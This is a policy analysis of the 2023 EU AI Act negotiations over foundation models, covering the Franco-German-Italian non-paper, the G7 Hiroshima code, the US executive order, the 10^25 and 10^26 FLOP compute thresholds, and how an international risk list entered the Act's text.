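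France, Germany and Italy are the only EU member states in the G7. Spain, which held the Council presidency and was negotiating for all 27 governments, had been represented there only through the EU, which also takes part. The three had helped to write the principles they were recommending to Spain, so they were in a good position to know what the G7 had agreed. Italy, as the next G7 chair, also had some interest in giving the process more weight.

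### Whether the G7 code made EU rules unnecessary

The non-paper does not explain why the G7 principles would be a reason to keep duties for foundation models out of the law. The argument that its authors seem to have had in mind has three steps:

1. An agreed international code for developers of advanced AI exists.
2. Stricter rules in the EU alone would diverge from it, to the disadvantage of companies in Europe.
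3. The EU should therefore rely on the code and leave foundation models out of the Act's binding rules.

Only governments had agreed to the G7 code, and the G7's leaders had so far promised only to develop proposals for monitoring it. Many of its actions are also too general to apply as they stand. Under the code, for example, developers should put in place "appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property and share information "as appropriate". Someone would have had to turn such wording into requirements that an authority could check. The three governments seem to have recognised the problem, because they proposed new codes that could follow the G7 principles and did not ask the EU to adopt the G7's text.

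The claim about divergence is harder to reconcile with the code. The code lets each jurisdiction decide how to implement it, so turning it into law would be consistent with the agreement. The European Commission regarded the code as a complement to the Act, and von der Leyen welcomed it as "reflecting EU values". She had endorsed the same leaders' statement as the French, German and Italian heads of government. The United States also went beyond the code, since Biden introduced mandatory reporting on the day it was published.

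The argument for international consistency is stronger when it concerns the content of the rules rather than their legal force. Parliament wanted providers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The G7 code only encourages developers to respect copyright, so a company could have followed the code and still have had extra work to do in the EU. This gave governments that cared about consistency a reason to oppose that duty. They had much less reason to oppose duties to test models, reduce risks and protect model weights, because the G7 was asking the same companies to do all of these.

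The proposal from the three governments itself differed from the code in several ways:

| | Hiroshima code | Franco-German-Italian proposal | Tiered approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with the most advanced systems | All developers of foundation models | All, with heavier duties for the most capable models |
| Main requirements | Testing, risk reduction, security and public reports | A model card for each model | Information from all; risk reduction for the most capable |
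| Testing by outsiders | Yes | No explicit requirement | Yes, for the most capable |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Model card mandatory, no sanctions at first | Binding |

The code's demands on developers are closer to the tiered approach that the three governments were resisting than to their own proposal. It covers only the most advanced systems and calls for measures "commensurate to the risks", which is much like placing heavier duties on more capable models. It resembles the governments' proposal mainly in having no sanctions.

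The two texts also rest on different views of where the risk comes from. Italy, France and Germany located it in the uses of AI rather than in the technology. The G7 wanted developers to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons before a model reached the market or had any application. The three governments had agreed to the G7's text and, two days later, to the Bletchley Declaration, which emphasized developers' responsibility. Their non-paper does not explain how these positions fit together.

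Even if stricter EU rules would have diverged from the code, that alone would not have justified relying on it, because the code has no enforcement mechanism. Bareis asked in Verfassungsblog how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and described the non-paper's proposal as lofty principles with no external check. The second criticism is unfair, because the non-paper did provide for an authority that could check model cards and publish suspected violations. Bad publicity can matter a great deal to a company that sells to banks and hospitals, though less to one whose customers have few alternatives. But neither the checks nor the publicity would have obliged a developer to make a dangerous model safer.

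Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who worked on the Act in Parliament, raised a different objection in his reply to the three governments. He wrote that self-regulation would also need minimum standards on openness, security and information sharing, and that Parliament was asking for exactly these in the Act (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). If so, turning voluntary promises into law would mostly affect companies that did not intend to keep them.

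The governments' best answer to Voss is that knowledge about these models was changing quickly, and an EU law is hard to amend, whereas a code can change whenever its authors agree. This argument underlies their objection to "un-tested norms" and does not depend on the G7. It is a good reason to leave technical methods to a code, but a weaker reason to leave the basic duty to test a model or reduce its risks out of the law, because that duty would not become obsolete when the methods improved.

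On 15 November, three days before the non-paper, Brando Benifei said that negotiators could perhaps break the deadlock by taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future AI body and to implementing acts. "But delegating is not the desired scenario," he added, according to Agence Europe. He spoke too early to be replying to the G7 argument, but his objection applies to it even more strongly, because implementing acts, unlike the G7 code, would have been binding law.

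Benifei raised his concern again in March 2025, after the Act had passed. He and other negotiators, including the representative of the Spanish presidency, protested against a draft of the code of practice that made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, asked the Commission to reject any code that did not reflect the Act's core principles. The negotiators wrote, in a passage that Eunews quoted, that voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention" of the 2023 agreement.

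### How the non-paper changed the talks

Parliament's side reacted angrily. "This is a declaration of war," an unnamed parliament official told the news site Euractiv (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). The Commission circulated a compromise text that combined some binding duties with codes of practice.

Opposition from France, Germany and Italy affected the Council's position. The Spanish presidency had been proposing heavier duties for the most capable models. A few weeks later, at a technical meeting on 27 November, it told Parliament's team that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The three countries have large populations, and population counts in Council votes, so the presidency could not easily make a deal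 without them.

Parliament's negotiators were prepared to accept a code if the law also contained basic obligations for all developers, such as giving technical information to the companies that built on their models. For models that posed systemic risks, they still wanted binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. They suggested that the AI Office could examine the technical documentation and evaluate the models. They also offered to let the criteria for distinguishing between models change as the technology developed, which partly answered the worry about writing untested norms into law.

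Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, also urged France, Germany and Italy not to give in to the technology industry's claims that the Act would stifle innovation. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that people would see an Act without foundation models as a "historic failure". The disagreement was still open on the morning of the final trilogue. Eunews (2023) described foundation models as the real hurdle among three unresolved subjects, because the three governments had refused for weeks to support the tiered approach.

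### The American order and Bletchley as arguments for a law

On 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit, Ursula von der Leyen told governments and companies that "we must put in place binding principled rules" (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She said public authorities needed powers to intervene "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". She compared binding rules to the guardrails on a motorway, which let traffic keep moving safely.

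She used the international discussions as support. The debate had become so intense, "for example in our G7 Hiroshima process", that it was now clearer what governments needed to do. She proposed a system with four parts:

- independent scientists with the means to evaluate AI systems
- internationally accepted procedures for testing safety
- routine reporting and investigation of serious incidents
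- an international system of alerts from trusted experts

She then presented the European AI Office as the body that could supervise the most advanced models along these lines. It would enforce common rules in all 27 member states and cooperate with the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just announced. Negotiators were still discussing this part of the AI Act, so she was using the summit to argue for it. Her general principle was that a developer's responsibility should grow with the capability and risk of its model. That is the reasoning behind the tiered approach, which three of the EU's largest governments rejected sixteen days later.

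Given this speech, von der Leyen's endorsement of the G7 code three days earlier does not support the non-paper's argument. She wanted companies to follow the code and public authorities to have powers over companies that did not. But she led the institution that had proposed the Act, so her belief in binding rules can be explained without the G7 or Bletchley.

Others on the European side had also supported both international cooperation and a law, mostly before the autumn. In April 2023, Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache called on the Commission and President Biden to organise a global AI summit (Agence Europe, *'AI Act', European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*). They were preparing Parliament's binding rules for foundation models at the same time and evidently did not consider the summit a substitute. In September, after meetings in Washington, Tudorache welcomed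 a new willingness among American lawmakers to act on AI (interview in Axios, *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington*, 2023). On earlier visits, he had mostly explained the EU's approach.

Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, supported voluntary measures until the AI Act applied. Euronews (2023) reported in May that he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had agreed to develop a voluntary pact for that period. Breton said at the time that complying with European rules was not "pick-and-choose". In June, Breton (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence* that regulation would give start-ups the legal certainty they needed to innovate. This directly answered the claim that a law would hold them back, but it concerned the European market and came more than four months before the order and the summit.

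Carme Artigas, who led the talks for the Council, focused on the timetable. On 6 December she told reporters that "the important thing is to reach a political agreement", and that technical work would continue afterwards so that the EU could finish the law before the parliamentary term ended in spring. The approaching European elections gave everyone who wanted a law a strong reason to hurry, regardless of what the US or UK governments did.

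The most developed argument based on the American order came from outside the negotiation. Two days after Biden signed the order, Hadrien Pouget, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* (2023). Some member states feared that the EU would be regulating alone, to the benefit of American companies, and Pouget wrote that the voluntary White House commitments had been "cold comfort" to them. He argued that the order showed Europeans they would not be acting alone, because it moved towards enforceable requirements for American developers.

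Pouget also thought the order could help with drafting. The EU could use the order's definitions and its list of information that companies had to report as a reference. It could also copy the order's flexibility by putting the basic requirements in the law and leaving details to later acts. He added that the order was not a blueprint for the EU and that new legislation from Congress remained crucial. His article shows that the idea of borrowing from the order was circulating in Europe five weeks before the final deal, though not that any negotiator followed his advice.

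The order gave Pouget's argument only limited support, because it required developers to report to the government but not to reduce risks. A French official worried about competitiveness could have replied that even the Americans were asking only for information. That reply would have supported something like the model card, but with penalties for companies that did not provide the information. The order therefore weakened the case for having no enforceable duties, but it did not settle how demanding those duties should be.

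Bareis used the order more bluntly in Verfassungsblog on 5 December, the day before the final trilogue. In response to the claim that Europe had to avoid regulation to compete internationally, he wrote that even the US government had reversed its deregulatory position and now required developers of foundation models to notify it of all their red-team safety tests. This overstated both the change and the requirement, because the administration had been calling for legislation since July and the order covered only very large models. But he was right on the main point, that the United States had introduced a mandatory rule for foundation models while the non-paper proposed that the EU begin without sanctions.

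Supporters used Bletchley in a similar way. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* contrasted the summit's discussion of serious risks from frontier models with the proposal by France, Germany and Italy to focus on applications. The contrast was fair, because a law that regulates only applications does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone builds a product with it. But the summit's declaration left each government to decide how to respond to that danger.

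Arguments that relied on the US order also lost their force when Trump revoked it in January 2025. By that summer, as CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes, some European leaders were calling for a pause in the AI Act because they feared that a lightly regulated America would leave Europe behind. Pouget had hoped the order would calm this same fear.

### The G7 argument and the protection of European companies

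At the time, reporters and campaigners attributed the three governments' position mainly to a wish to protect domestic AI companies, especially Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including meetings with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also a guest at a cabinet retreat in August.

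Mistral had been founded only that spring and had about 20 employees, but its chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron. O had also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. As a minister in 2022, however, he had argued for more regulation and said he would accept different frameworks in the EU and the United States to get it.

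Mistral and Aleph Alpha based their arguments on the nature of the technology, and these arguments did not depend on an international code. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to the programming language C in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November, two days before the non-paper. Governments ban malware written in C, he argued, but do not regulate the language itself. Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers also called for rules on applications rather than models.

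The non-paper's central claim, that the risk lies in the application, is the same as the companies'. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the German government had picked it up from Aleph Alpha. This is possible, but both could have taken it from the Commission's original proposal of 2021, which was built around the uses of AI. The Council's position of 2022 mostly kept that approach. The meetings gave the companies every opportunity to persuade ministers, and the timing fits, but this does not establish who convinced whom.

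The wish to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha also doesn't explain why the three governments wanted the same rules for everyone in their non-paper. A tiered approach would have put the heaviest duties mostly on American companies, so it should have appealed to governments that only wanted to spare small European developers. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten providers would be in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

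Rinke (2023) gives their explanation in the Reuters report *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. If the rules bound only large providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and buy from them less often. Another possible reason is that both start-ups were raising large sums to build more powerful models, and their governments may have expected them to reach the top tier. In either case, commercial interests explain the rejection of two tiers better than the G7 code does, because the code itself singles out the most advanced systems.

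Mistral and Aleph Alpha were content with the result. Mensch later called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said a lot of work had led to significant improvements "on the finish line". In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which planned to invest €15 million in it. Green members of Parliament then asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The question was reasonable, but the partnership alone does not prove that the two companies coordinated during the negotiation.

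The G7 argument seems less important than these interests. Several governments had objected to Parliament's rules before the code existed, and the ministers in Rome set out the core of the Franco-German-Italian position without mentioning it. Without its sentence on the G7, the non-paper would still have proposed the same model cards, governance body and delay before sanctions. The code may still have made self-regulation easier to defend, because the president of the Commission had just endorsed a voluntary text for the same developers. Only the non-paper's drafters could confirm whether they cited the code for that reason.

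## The compute threshold: 10^26 in the American order, 10^25 in the EU text

The most visible resemblance between Executive Order 14110 and the EU's compromise is that both used the amount of computation in a model's training to pick out the models that needed special attention. The order of 30 October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU negotiators' text of 6 December set it at 10^25. The Spanish presidency's note of 17 October had already used training computation as a trigger, so only the number, and not the rule itself, could have come from the published order.

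### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

For a language model, the total depends mainly on the number of parameters and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer first works out the model's prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

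training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So its training compute was about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold, but well under half the American one.

A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the hours its chips ran by the speed they reached. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for this model on Nvidia's H100. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations per second in a common training format, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. That gives a total of about 4.4 × 10^25, roughly a sixth more than the first estimate. The difference does not matter for Llama 3.1, but it could determine whether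 a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

The EU threshold is a total of 10^25 operations, which even a slow computer can reach if it runs for long enough. The abbreviation "FLOPS" causes confusion because it often means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains the threshold that way.

At the speed assumed above, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that is about $21 million, and 10^26 operations cost about $210 million. Staff and failed experiments add to these costs. The European Commission has likewise estimated that training a model at the EU threshold costs tens of millions.

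### What happened to a developer above each threshold

The order set its main threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and a second at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. The second threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

The order also required owners to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data centre, were networked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory together perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed. The government would therefore have known who owned equipment that could produce a reportable model within weeks.

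The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The figures in the order applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions.

The EU threshold was in Article A of *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, the text under negotiation when the final trilogue began. Under Article A, a model had "systemic risk" if it had high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute was presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

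| | Executive Order 14110 | EU text of 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Operations that count | Integer and floating-point | Floating-point |
| Other compute thresholds | 10^23 for biological models; 10^20 per second for clusters | None |
| Effect of crossing the main threshold | Reports to the government | Presumption that brings safety duties |
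| Way for a developer to contest it | None in the order | Arguments that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Who could change the figure | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |

A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that did little except translate would have had nothing to report under the American threshold. In the EU, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it would cross it. With the notification, it could have argued that the model "exceptionally" posed no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission found the argument too weak, the company would have had to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it against attackers.

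The Commission could also classify a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It then had to justify that classification, whereas the developer of a model above the threshold had to show that the model was an exception.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave less weight to this difference. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) expected developers above the threshold in either place to spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies. That was a fair warning, but the agencies would have had different powers. American officials could demand information about a dangerous model, while the EU text required the developer to make the model safer.

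### The idea was in the EU's drafts before the order

The presidency's paper of 17 October, which Euractiv saw at the time, had three tiers. The first set duties for all foundation models, the second set heavier duties for "very capable" models, and the third covered general-purpose AI systems with large numbers of business or private users.

A lobbying document confirms that the tier for "very capable" models depended on compute. The European AI Forum, an association of European AI companies, published the statement with Aleph Alpha and two other German start-ups on 24 October, the day of the trilogue and six days before the American order. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the tier as one "to be defined based on computing power measured in FLOPS". The association and the start-ups had no reason to exaggerate the role of FLOP, since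 they wanted to remove it.

They argued that there was no correlation between training compute and what a model can do. This was too strong, because models with far more training compute have generally been much more capable, although two models with the same amount can differ a great deal. They also objected, more convincingly, that a fixed figure would need constant updating and that companies could find ways around it. That month, Google (2023) had also called compute an unsuitable criterion.

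The start-ups proposed to sort models by openness instead. Developers that published their model, documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have had few further duties, while those that kept their model closed would have needed outside red-teaming before release and audits afterwards. This would have rewarded companies for letting others inspect their work, but it would also have placed the lightest duties on developers of dangerous models that anyone could download.

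The tiers predated the presidency's paper. At the trilogue of 2–3 October, the Commission had orally suggested that negotiators work on a "two-tier compromise solution", according to *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) by Open Future, a European think tank. Open Future said the suggestion resembled a proposal it had published in July.

EU officials could have heard about the American plans before the order came out. The White House had announced in September that it was preparing one, and the Commission was in regular contact with the administration through the Trade and Technology Council. There is no known account of the two sides discussing a compute threshold there. If they did, either side could have got the idea from the other.

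Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, has suggested that the EU negotiation had some influence on the American order. In an interview in *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin 2024), he said that Parliament had kept members of Congress informed about the negotiation. He thought this had "helped a lot" in how the White House prepared the order, and he saw many similar approaches in the two texts. He had first-hand knowledge of Parliament's contacts but not of what happened inside the White House, and he had an interest in crediting his own law. He did not name the compute threshold as one of the similarities, and the Americans cannot have taken theirs from Parliament's position of June 2023, which had none.

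There are two simpler explanations for the shared idea than one side copying the other. One is that the EU had recently passed two laws built in much the same way. The Digital Services Act puts heavier duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it exceeds certain thresholds for size and users, and lets the company contest this. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares the compromise to both. Officials who had worked on those laws would have found a rebuttable numerical presumption ordinary, and needed only a suitable number for AI models.

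The other possible explanation is a common source. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a paper on regulating frontier AI. The paper described "one simple approach": treating any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous enough to regulate. People working on AI policy in Brussels and Washington could have read it three months before the presidency's paper.

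*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, with first suggesting compute as a measure for regulation. However, the paper it cites is a study of how fast training compute had grown. That study gave lawmakers useful data but did not propose a legal threshold.

### Which models each threshold would have caught in December 2023

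The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 decided whether the top tier would initially include any models. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) just before the final trilogue. The memo listed no models above 10^26 and two above 10^25: GPT-4 and an unconfirmed model from the American start-up Inflection.

The law professor Philipp Hacker gave a similar count in a statement the day after the deal (Hacker 2023). He knew of only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models above 10^25. Google had announced Gemini on 6 December, the day the final trilogue began.

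Most of these figures are estimates because companies had begun to keep such details secret. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, which The Future Society estimated at 2.1 × 10^25. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated about 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model. Inflection announced about 10^25 for Inflection-2. For the two open models below, the developers published parameter and token counts, so anyone can calculate the training compute with the formula.

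| Model | Developer | Training compute in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | About 5 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | About 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | About 10^25 | Unclear | No |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 3.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 8.4 × 10^23 | No | No |

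xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap, had already exceeded the order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. But a Chinese company without an American subsidiary would not have had to report to the US government.

The Future Society also counted eight models between 10^24 and 10^25. Six companies had models above 10^24: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had none, so even a threshold ten times lower than the EU's would not have covered their existing models.

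### Why the EU may have chosen 10^25

The Future Society wrote that the exact thresholds under consideration by negotiators "remain hotly debated", with proposals from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the same range but cites The Future Society for it, so it does not independently confirm the range.

At the low end of that range, a threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have put university projects in the same tier as GPT-4. Training a model with a billion parameters on 170 billion tokens takes about that much compute, which costs about $2,000 at the prices used above. A threshold of 10^26, at the high end, would have left the tier empty. The Future Society did not say who proposed which figure. The 10^26 figure may have come from the order, but it could just as easily have come from the July paper.

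The order was already public when the negotiators began working out the details. On 7 November, Euractiv revealed the presidency's first draft of duties for foundation models, which called the most powerful ones "high-impact". The next day, nine days after Biden signed the order, the offices of Tudorache and Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, sent members a reaction with a first set of criteria for identifying these models. The American figure could have influenced them, but both offices were responding to a Spanish draft, and the Spanish had been planning to use compute since October.

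The text of 6 December was a revised version of a Commission proposal, so Commission officials may well have added the figure. One criterion in Article A of the text refers partly to itself, and a later paragraph mentions "thresholds" though the article contains only one. So the drafters had probably just removed another criterion, and they may have changed the figure late as well.

Soon after the deal, the Commission told journalists in a technical briefing that 10^25 was an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models of the day, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. It expected to add other benchmarks over time.

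This explanation fits the law better than the idea that the EU borrowed its threshold from the order. The EU defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and in early December 2023 GPT-4 was widely regarded as the most advanced model in use. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4 from the presumption of high-impact capabilities, even though it set the standard. Among whole powers of ten, 10^25 and perhaps 10^24 would have included GPT-4 without also covering many less advanced models. American officials, by contrast, wanted a threshold that no existing model would meet.

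The wording also suggests that the EU text was not based on the order. The EU text does not count integer operations, has no lower threshold for biological models and does not mention computing clusters. A drafter working from the order would have had to leave out all three, which were its most distinctive features. The EU drafters were evidently willing to acknowledge outside work where they had used it, since the text refers to "international approaches" in a passage on risks and in its article on codes of practice. Article A contains no such reference.

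Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's team on the AI Act, compared the two figures at an event in Geneva in April 2024. Diplo's *Session-Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024), an automatic transcript, records him saying that the Americans had a higher threshold of 10^26 and the EU "this lower threshold". His remark shows that he knew the American figure by then, but he did not say that one led to the other.

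The order may have had a smaller effect. The presidency's October paper proposed using FLOP but left the threshold to be defined. Thirteen days later, the American government published a precise figure. This could have reassured negotiators who doubted that a law should contain one, much as the analyst Hadrien Pouget had hoped when he suggested the order as a reference for EU drafting, or given them a figure to start from and then lower. Both effects are plausible, but no documents or testimony support either. An account from someone close to the drafting, such as Kai Zenner or Benifei's adviser Laura Caroli, could change this assessment.

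The July paper does not explain the EU's figure either. Its example was 10^26, so it may well be the source of the American threshold, although the order does not cite it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* says the EU's rule adopts the paper's "simple" approach, but that it is unclear how the lower threshold relates to it. Most likely, the EU took an already familiar type of rule and set the figure just low enough to include GPT-4.

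Industry pressure may have kept the EU threshold from being set lower. France, Germany and Italy had opposed a top tier altogether, and a threshold that affected only two or three American models would have been easier for them to accept. There is no direct evidence of such a bargain, but it would explain why the figure disappointed people who wanted stricter rules. Hacker approved of the duties for the top tier but called the threshold too high.

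The Future Society wanted binding duties from 10^24 FLOP. It estimated that even Parliament's June rules, the strictest proposed, would cost a developer only 1.34 per cent of its total investment in a model of that size, and 0.42 per cent at 10^25. These percentages are probably too low for small companies, because about €41 million of the €61 million it assumed for a 10^24 model was for staff, a figure it derived from OpenAI's spending. Mistral had about 20 employees, so the estimated compliance cost of about €800,000 would have been a much larger share of its budget, though still affordable for a company raising hundreds of millions.

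*Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster just after the deal, noted that the 10^25 threshold in earlier drafts would be lower than the American 10^26, and warned that the EU's criteria were not yet clear. The final Act kept 10^25, in Article 51.

### The thresholds since 2023

The American threshold has outlasted the order that introduced it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order's threshold as the first of its kind in practice. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislature had already used 10^26 in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

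A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase copied word for word from the order. The EU text copies no comparable wording from the order. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

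Crossing the threshold now has greater consequences in California than it had under the order. There, developers of frontier models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. But Llama 3.1, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is still below the Californian threshold and above the European one.

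In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that added a lower threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. This test determines which developers have the basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance consultancy, observes that most capable language models on the market exceed the threshold. The American order uses the same figure for biological models, but for a different purpose, and the match is almost certainly a coincidence.

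The guidelines raised the entry point considerably. A recital in the December 2023 text had suggested that models with at least a billion parameters could be general enough to count. A one-billion-parameter model would need almost 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

The EU's threshold for systemic risk was still 10^25 in the spring of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called it outdated and expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but by April it had not committed to doing so. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models were due to begin that August.

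Counts of the models above 10^25 vary widely. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported 12 in April and more than 30 in May, attributing both counts to data from Epoch AI. The higher count is more credible because Epoch had already found more than 30 by the middle of 2025.

Fewer models have passed 10^26 FLOP than 10^25, and they are harder to count because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from 2025, took several times 10^26 FLOP. Many of the strongest models of late 2026 have probably passed 10^26 too. No known general-purpose model met the American threshold in 2023, but it now covers part of the frontier, as the EU's did when GPT-4 was a frontier model.

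This was predictable from the growth in training compute, which was doubling about every 5.2 months, according to the April article from Tech Jack Solutions. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, enough to cover the gap between the EU and American thresholds that looked so large in December 2023.

Compute has also become a less reliable sign of what a model can do. In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, and said it performed about as well as its 405-billion-parameter model from July. Llama 3.3 took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which put it below the EU threshold, while the July model was above it. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after a user asks a question, and a training threshold does not count that compute.

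Tudorache said in his interview that FLOP "might be totally irrelevant in one year's time" and that the negotiators had made the criteria flexible for that reason. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) also criticised the Act's reliance on compute. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its project had support from Amazon and Microsoft.

Whether the EU should raise its threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to find the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, 10^25 is now too low. If it is meant to find dangerous models, there is a case for leaving it alone or even lowering it, because a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2023 did not become safer when larger models appeared, and better training methods mean that a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do more than GPT-4 could. The Commission can avoid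 part of the problem by accepting rebuttals from developers of harmless models and designating dangerous models below the threshold, but it would then have to judge many more models individually.

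## How the G7 list of risks entered the AI Act's text

The compute threshold determines which developers have to look for systemic risks, but it doesn't specify the risks. The negotiators' text of 6 December 2023 describes them partly in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital lists eight kinds of risk that "international approaches" had identified. Seven come from the Hiroshima code, mostly word for word and in the same order, and the eighth comes from the Bletchley Declaration.

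### The list and its possible sources

The recital in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* has three sentences. The first gives examples of systemic risks, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes. The second lists factors that increase these risks, including a model's capabilities, reach and access to tools. The third gives the international list.

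Four outside texts could have supplied the list. In the White House commitments, companies promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects when red-teaming their models. The Hiroshima code lists seven such subjects. Executive Order 14110 gives three examples of dangerous abilities in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the Bletchley Declaration mentions several risks in passing.

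| Risk | EU text, 6 December | White House list, July | Hiroshima code | Definition in the US order | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | None | None | "evasion of human control or oversight" | Same words as the EU text |
| Weapons | "development, design acquisition, or use"; includes nuclear | "development, design, acquisition, or use"; no nuclear | Same words as the EU text; includes nuclear | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use"; includes nuclear | "biotechnology" |
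| Cyberattacks | "offensive cyber capabilities" | "Cyber capabilities" | Same words as the EU text | "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "cybersecurity" |
| Use of tools | "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | "control physical systems" | Same words as the EU text | None | None |
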